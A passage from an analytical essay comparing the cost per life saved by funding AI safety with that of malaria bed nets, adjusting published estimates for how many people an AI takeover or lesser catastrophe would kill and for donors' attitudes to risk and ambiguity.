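| 10% | $6,000 | $5,790 | $5,640 |
| 25% | $6,930 | $6,290 | $5,860 |

Dropping the assumption that every AI catastrophe kills everyone therefore makes AI safety compare less well with nets for two reasons. At a 10% risk, going from m = 1 to m = 0.61 raises the cost per life for AI safety by 64% and lowers it for nets by about 3%. The change for nets is small enough to ignore unless the donor thinks catastrophe is very likely.

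### What governments are willing to pay

Governments accept a far higher cost per life saved when they decide whether a safety measure is worthwhile. They start from what people will pay to avoid a small risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and US agencies set it at about $10 million.

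The value placed on preventing a death depends heavily on income. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences*, which reports a GiveWell-funded survey in Ghana and Kenya, found a central value of $40,721 for preventing the death of someone aged five or over. An American programme can easily pass a cost-benefit test that values a life at $10 million and still be a poor way to save lives worldwide.

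Shulman and Thornley recommend that the US government spend up to $400 billion over a decade on reducing the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They expect this to make a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people at least 0.1 percentage points less likely.

At that death toll, the programme would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. Valuing each at $7 million, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, gives $1.27 trillion. Because the benefits come later, they are discounted by 7% a year for ten years. That leaves $646 billion, well above the $400 billion cost, so the programme passes a cost-benefit test.

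A donor who values everyone equally would count five million lives saved worldwide from cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points. At a cost of $400 billion, that is $80,000 per life, nearly 15 times the cost for nets and twice what the people in IDinsight's survey thought a life was worth. Shulman and Thornley consider a cut of 0.5 points more realistic, which would bring the cost down to $16,000 per life. Spending $400 billion on nets would cost far more per life than nets do today, but a private donor has much less to spend.

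These figures are also a poor guide to AI safety, which would get at most about $10 billion of the money. To save lives as cheaply as bed nets do, that $10 billion would have to cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills five billion people by about 0.036 percentage points, roughly a third of the minimum reduction that Shulman and Thornley expect from the whole programme.

The gap is just as wide for years of life. American health researchers often cite a limit of $50,000 per year of healthy life, and Shulman and Thornley calculate that adjusting it for inflation and growth would raise it to more than $100,000. Coefficient Giving now requires its global health grants to save a year of healthy life for every $100.

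*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values each life at $10 million. In its baseline model, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP each year. Across ten million random combinations of the inputs, optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP, and it is at least 1% in 65% of cases and zero in 33%. These results don't count future generations.

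Jones's baseline inputs don't seem to support even the 1%. Over ten years, 1% of GDP comes to about $8,500 per American. On the model's own formula, this lowers the risk by:

**1% × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5^0.1) ≈ 0.033 percentage points**

That is about $25 million per American life, two and a half times the value Jones assigns to a life. The model appears to include the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one year.

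The conclusion can still hold if the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the cost falls to about $5 million per American life, which passes the test. Some of that 5% is the risk of disempowerment, which might kill nobody, but the spending would still pass at about $8 million per life if 61% of people died on average. At the same 5% risk, if we count everyone in the world and assume that everyone dies, spending 1% of US GDP would save lives at roughly $200,000 each, about 37 times the cost of saving a life with bed nets.

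## How far the estimates fall

Dividing the cost per life by the average loss, m, corrects an estimate that treats every existential catastrophe as extinction. The table shows the results for four published costs. $125 and $1,250 are the ends of the range for the fund proposed in 2022, $375 is the 2022 forum estimate for AI safety, and $12,000 is the top of the range from Denkenberger's group.

The values of m come from guesses about who dies when AI takes control. The 2023 forum exchange assumed that a tenth of catastrophes kill everyone and the rest harm nobody, which gives 0.1. Greenblatt's figures for Redwood Research give 0.25 if only extinctions count and 0.51 if all deaths count. Levin's figures give 0.89. Costs in bold are below the $5,500 per life saved that GiveWell reports for malaria nets.

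| Cost per life if everyone dies | m = 0.1 | m = 0.25 | m = 0.51 | m = 0.89 | Break-even m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $125 | **$1,250** | **$500** | **$245** | **$140** | 0.02 |
| $375 | **$3,750** | **$1,500** | **$735** | **$420** | 0.07 |
| $1,250 | $12,500 | **$5,000** | **$2,450** | **$1,400** | 0.23 |
| $12,000 | $120,000 | $48,000 | $23,500 | $13,500 | None (2.2) |

AI safety is cheaper than nets in 11 of the 16 cases. At $375 per life, it stays cheaper as long as the average catastrophe harms people more than 7% as much as extinction would. At $12,000, nets are cheaper even if every catastrophe kills everyone. The death toll changes which is cheaper only in the $1,250 row, where AI safety is more expensive than nets at 0.1 and slightly cheaper at 0.25.

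A higher benchmark changes these limits. If the next life saved through global health costs $13,000, the most it is likely to cost after this year's surge in funding, the $1,250 estimate breaks even at an m of about 0.10 and the $12,000 estimate at 0.92. With inputs this rough, it would not mean much if AI safety then came out slightly cheaper, at $12,500 per life, or slightly more expensive, at $13,500.

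All four values of m are for takeovers. For an even mix of takeovers and nonlethal gradual losses of control, m is about 0.40, as calculated earlier. The $375 estimate then rises to $940 and the $1,250 estimate to about $3,100, both still below the cost for nets.

Dividing by m is a mistake when an estimate already starts from extinction risk, as Lewis's $98,000 does. Hazem's $1,800 also needs no correction if its 0.75% risk is a probability of extinction. If the 0.75% covers every AI catastrophe, m has to be above 0.33 for AI safety to save more lives per dollar than the alternative. Greenblatt's estimates put m above that level if all deaths are counted, but not if only deaths from extinction are.

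### Adding deaths to the 2023 exchange

The two people who redid the calculation in 2023 put AI safety about three times ahead of global health, without counting any deaths in catastrophes short of extinction. With Greenblatt's average toll of 35% for those cases, the average loss is:

**m = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.415**

The $500 million then saves about 1.33 million lives at $377 each, up from 320,000 lives. That is about 13 times as many lives per dollar as global health spending saves, up from three times. If each survivor also loses a fifth of a life, the ratio rises to 17.

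On these inputs, more than three quarters of the lives saved would otherwise be lost in catastrophes that don't kill everyone. But the 13-fold lead over nets still depends on the guess that $500 million would solve 1% of the problem. If it solved 0.05%, nets would save more lives per dollar.

### Life-years and a larger field

The $375 estimate counts all lives equally, regardless of age, and dates from when the field was much smaller. Accounting for either age or the field's growth makes AI safety look less cost-effective.

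If a catastrophe is ten years away, the average person alive today would lose about 30 years of life to it. At $375 per life saved, the cost is $12.50 per year of life if the catastrophe would kill everyone, compared with about $95 for nets. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* uses 32.5 years instead of 30, which would make little difference.

Adjusting for the size of the field takes more guesswork. The $375 per life is an average over $3 billion of extra spending, and funders have now spent roughly that much. If each doubling of total spending removes the same amount of risk, and the total was around $300 million in 2022, the next dollar reduces risk about 40% as much as the average dollar did, which raises the cost per life to roughly $1,000. Counting people instead of money gives a similar answer, since the field had about 400 staff in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025.

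| Version of the $375 estimate | m = 0.1 | m = 0.25 | m = 0.51 | m = 0.89 | Nets | Break-even m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per life, as published | **$3,750** | **$1,500** | **$735** | **$420** | $5,500 | 0.07 |
| Per year of life | $125 | **$50** | **$25** | **$14** | $95 | 0.13 |
| Per life, today's field | $10,000 | **$4,000** | **$1,960** | **$1,120** | $5,500 | 0.18 |

If a donor makes both changes at once, m must be about 0.35 for AI safety to come out ahead. Greenblatt's estimate of deaths from extinction alone is no longer high enough, but his estimate of all deaths still is, with some room to spare.

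The field is still growing, so m also affects how long AI safety saves lives more cheaply than nets. Suppose AI safety's cost per life keeps rising in proportion to total spending, and funders keep adding the $1.85 billion a year they expect to give in 2026. Nets then become cheaper after about seven months if m is 0.25, about three years if it is 0.51, and about six years if it is 0.89. All of these periods would be longer if the cost of saving lives through global health also rose.

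### Which guess decides the answer

Raising m from 0.1 to 0.89 changes the cost per life by a factor of nine, but the published prices for cutting the risk by one in a million differ by a factor of almost 4,000. In the first table, the winner changes down every column but only once along a row.

Some of that range comes from estimates with unusual assumptions, but a more careful range is still wide. *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, Clatterbuck's 2024 talk on work by Rethink Priorities, reports that existential risk researchers typically expect an effective project to remove between 0.1 and 10 basis points (0.001 to 0.1 percentage points) of risk per $1 billion. If a catastrophe kills everyone, this corresponds to a cost of $125 to $12,500 per life, almost exactly the range in the first table. Clatterbuck names the amount of risk removed per $1 billion as one of the main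 factors in comparisons between existential risk and other causes.

To match nets at $5,500 per life, $1 billion of AI safety spending has to remove:

**0.23 / m basis points of risk**

| Average loss (m) | Basis points needed per $1 billion | Chance of reaching that |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 32% |
| 0.25 | 0.91 | 52% |
| 0.51 | 0.45 | 68% |
| 0.89 | 0.26 | 80% |

The last column assumes that the true figure lies within the researchers' range and that every doubling within it is equally likely. AI safety's chance of being the better buy ranges from about one in three at the lowest death toll to four in five at the highest. The researchers were describing *effective* projects, so these chances would be lower if some of the money achieved nothing.

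A donor who wants to save as many lives as possible on average should use the average estimate rather than these chances, because the gains in the good cases are much larger than the losses in the bad ones. On the same assumption, the average risk reduction is about 2.1 basis points per $1 billion, or $580 per life saved if a catastrophe would kill everyone. AI safety is then the better choice at any m above about 0.11. But half of that average comes from the most optimistic 15% of cases, and no experiment has shown that spending can reduce the risk that much.

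The amount of risk a dollar removes therefore matters far more than the number of deaths. A donor with a few days for research would learn more by studying what particular projects achieve than by trying to settle whether Greenblatt or Levin is right.

### When high risk and high death tolls go together

So far, m has been the same number whatever the probability of catastrophe, p. A donor who is unsure about both will get the wrong answer by multiplying the average estimate of p by the average estimate of m if people who think catastrophe is more likely also tend to expect more deaths from it.

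Suppose the donor finds two views equally convincing. On the first, the probability of catastrophe is 20% and the average loss is 0.95. On the second, they are 2% and 0.2.

| | Probability (p) | Average loss (m) | Expected loss (p × m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic view | 20% | 0.95 | 19% |
| Optimistic view | 2% | 0.2 | 0.4% |
| Average | 11% | 0.575 | 9.7% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 11% × 0.575 = 6.3%, about a third too low. The correct figure is 9.7%, because nearly all of the probability of catastrophe comes from the pessimistic view, which is also the view on which almost everyone dies. For a donor who starts from the average probability of 11%, the m to use is 9.7 / 11, or 0.88. In general:

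**average of (p × m) = average p × average m + covariance of p and m**

The covariance between probability and deaths is positive when the two tend to be high together, negative when one tends to be high while the other is low, and zero when they are unrelated. If the person who gave the higher probability had given the lower estimate of deaths, the expected loss would have been only about 3%.

Yudkowsky and Soares fit the positive pattern because they think superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone. The pattern seems weak among less extreme views. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts thought catastrophe far more likely than superforecasters did, but the two groups roughly agreed on what share of catastrophes would be extinctions. Averaging the two groups' probabilities of extinction gives 1.69%. Multiplying their average probability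 of catastrophe by their average extinction share gives 1.51%, which is about a tenth too low.

The donor pays for a fall in p, which need not be proportional to p. If $1 billion cuts the risk by 1% of its size on both views, the pessimistic view still gets most of the weight, and m is still 0.88. But people often think catastrophe is very likely because the technical problem looks extremely hard. If the money therefore cuts the risk by only 0.1% of its size on the pessimistic view, but by 1% on the optimistic one, both cuts are 0.02 percentage points. The two views then deserve equal weight, and the simple average of 0.575 is correct. If the pessimist thinks the money achieves nothing, only the optimist's 0.2 should count.

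The best procedure is to calculate the lives saved separately on each view, using that view's probability, death toll and effect of spending, and then average the results.

### Preferring the surer option

Everything so far assumes that the donor wants to save the most lives on average, but people don't always choose the option with the highest average. Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* describes a choice between two sites for a bird reserve. One would certainly support 10 species. The other has a 60% chance of supporting 20 and a 40% chance of supporting none, which is 12 on average. Many people would choose the certain 10, and this doesn't seem unreasonable.

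Suppose $1 billion lowers the risk of takeover by one basis point and the average takeover kills 51% of 8 billion people. The donor then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing about 4.08 billion deaths, which is 408,000 lives saved on average. The same money spent on bed nets at $5,500 per life saves about 182,000. AI safety saves more than twice as many lives on average, but has a 99.99% chance of saving nobody.

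Laura Duffy's report for Rethink Priorities, *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, distinguishes three attitudes that could affect this choice. A donor might be especially averse to the worst outcomes for the world, to spending money that makes no difference or does harm, or to bets whose probabilities nobody really knows.

Donors' dislike of making no difference lowers the estimated value of AI safety spending more than any other attitude toward risk. Rethink Priorities measures this dislike with a choice between saving 10 people for certain and taking a chance of saving 1,000. Someone who cares only about the average number of lives saved takes the gamble if the chance is above 1%. According to Rethink Priorities, a donor who would insist on at least 3% should not give to any of the existential risk projects in its report.

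That sounds like a mild preference, but it has a large effect. One simple rule that fits the 3% choice is to raise the probability of success to the power of 1.31 before multiplying by the number of lives. This discounts small probabilities much more heavily than moderate ones. A 3% chance counts as 1%, but a 1 in 10,000 chance counts as about 1 in 175,000. The 408,000 lives from AI safety therefore shrink to about 23,000, one eighth of the figure for nets.

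By contrast, the rule gives extra weight to harm, so a small chance of *causing* a takeover counts for about 1.3 times its actual size. If the spending is more than about 4% as likely to cause a takeover as to prevent one, this donor would rather the money weren't spent. Few people who work on AI policy could rule out a ratio that high.

A good objection to this attitude is that it is partly about the donor's own role. A $1,000 donation has a 1 in 10 billion chance of making the difference, and the same rule makes that chance about 1,300 times smaller, compared with 17 times for the $1 billion donor. A million small donors could therefore find a project much less attractive than one donor giving the same total, though the project would do exactly the same for the people it might save. Clatterbuck, who helped develop one of these models, reports being less drawn to the attitude after working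 on the project, and more wary of unknown probabilities.

### Rethink Priorities' results for the next few generations

The dozen invented projects mentioned earlier, some of them quite likely to backfire, come from Duffy's companion report for Rethink Priorities. The report comes closer to this donor's question because it counts only people who will live in the next 120 to 180 years. Each project costs $100 million, and Duffy compares them all with malaria nets.

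The table gives five of the nine projects that Duffy didn't class as implausible. Each result is a multiple of the result for nets under the same attitude. "Negative" means the donor would rather do nothing. The two difference-making columns use different models of a mild dislike of having no effect or doing harm.

| Average cut per $1 billion | Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is good | No aversion | Difference-making, ranked model | Difference-making, weighted model | Strong ambiguity aversion | Avoiding the worst |
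|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 basis points | 20% | 55% | 2.5 | Negative | Negative | Negative | 0.25 |
| 1.5 basis points | 90% | 55% | 10 | Negative | Negative | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1.6 basis points | 90% | 90% | 10 | 0.1 | 2 | 8 | 1.3 |
| 6.9 basis points | 20% | 55% | 42 | Negative | Negative | Negative | 6 |
| 7.2 basis points | 90% | 90% | 44 | Negative | 6 | 40 | 6 |

For donors with no aversion to risk, all five projects beat bed nets. Cautious donors care much more about the chance of doing harm than about the size of the average benefit. Most of them rate the project that removes 6.9 basis points of risk on average very poorly, while the one that removes 1.6 does fairly well because its effects are very likely to be good. The choice of invented projects is also quite favorable to the field, since all of them do good on average.

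The last column is surprising because Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*, an overview of the same research, predicts that people who want to avoid the worst outcomes will favour existential risk work *more* strongly. In Duffy's results, every project's lead over nets shrinks instead. This may be because the model also counts the suffering of farmed hens and shrimps among the terrible states of the world. With only a few generations of humans at stake, extinction may not be much worse than some of those states, so preventing it gets less extra weight. A donor who counts only people would probably get a result closer to the overview's.

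### Distrusting the probabilities

Ambiguity aversion applies well to AI safety because the probabilities are guesses. When someone at an AI lab gives a 10% chance of doom, the figure "can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A donor could reasonably treat that 10% differently from a 10% based on thousands of past cases.

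An ambiguity-averse donor considers several estimates and gives extra weight to the pessimistic ones. Suppose $1 billion might remove 10, 1 or 0.1 basis points of takeover risk, and m is 0.51. With equal weights, the spending saves 1.5 million lives on average, about eight times as many as nets. If the donor gives the most optimistic estimate a weight of only 10%, the middle one 30% and the most pessimistic one 60%, the average falls to 555,000, still three times as many as nets.

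So doubt about how much good the money does may not be enough to make nets the better choice, but doubt about whether it does any good has a much larger effect. If the worst estimate is that the spending adds 3 basis points of risk, the equally weighted average is still 1.1 million lives saved, but the pessimistic weights change it to about 200,000 lives lost. Similarly, in Duffy's results, strong ambiguity aversion barely changes the estimated value of the safer projects but makes some of the risky ones worse than doing nothing.

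Nets have uncertain effects too, but the donor knows roughly how uncertain they are. Even at the critics' figure of $20,000 per life, a $1 billion donation would save 50,000 people, and hardly anybody thinks nets kill more people than they save.

### Cautious donors and partial die-offs

Duffy appears to assume that an existential catastrophe kills everyone. For most of the projects, each basis point of risk removed per $1 billion corresponds to about 118 years of healthy life per $1,000. That implies a loss of 1.18 trillion years per catastrophe, about as many as 8 billion people would live in 147 years.

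People alive today have a total of about 320 billion years left to live, so leaving out later generations divides the benefit by 3.7. An m of 0.51 roughly halves what remains. With no risk aversion, the five projects in the table then save 0.3, 1.5, 1.4, 5.8 and 6.1 times as much life as nets, in row order. Four of them still save more than nets, but a modest change in the inputs could erase the two smallest leads.

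For the cautious donors, the correction shrinks the leads but generally leaves negative results negative, because a lower death toll reduces the value of preventing a catastrophe and the harm of causing one in the same proportion. The weighted model is a partial exception. It gives larger harms extra weight, so its results become slightly more favorable when fewer people die.

The spread of death tolls matters slightly to a donor who dislikes having no effect, although it doesn't change the average. Under the 1.31 rule, preventing 1 in 10,000 takeovers is worth 23,000 lives if every takeover kills 51% of people. If 51% of takeovers kill everyone and the rest kill nobody, the figure falls to 19,000, because the donor is less likely to save anyone.

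Counting smaller, more likely disasters raises this donor's risk-weighted estimate proportionally more than the average. Suppose the same $1 billion also has a 5 in 10,000 chance of preventing a recoverable catastrophe that would kill a tenth of humanity. The average number of lives saved doubles to about 808,000, while the risk-weighted figure nearly triples, from 23,000 to 67,000, still far below the 182,000 for nets. Duffy's model also includes catastrophes that aren't existential, and the riskier projects still come out negative, although the report doesn't give the effect of those catastrophes separately.

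Clatterbuck suggests that people who want to make a difference should look for work that does good even if there is no threat of extinction. Protective equipment and air filters are the clearest examples, since they save lives in ordinary epidemics and could hardly make a pandemic worse. Clatterbuck more tentatively rates AI governance and testing as fairly safe, a pause in AI development as riskier, and building new kinds of AI agents as riskier still.

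Some futures with survivors may be worse than extinction. Clatterbuck gives the example of people living for a long time in misery under an AI dictatorship. If survivors would be worse off than the dead, a donor who most wants to avoid the worst outcome should give those futures more weight than their probability alone would justify, and could value preventing a takeover more than someone who assumes that everyone dies.
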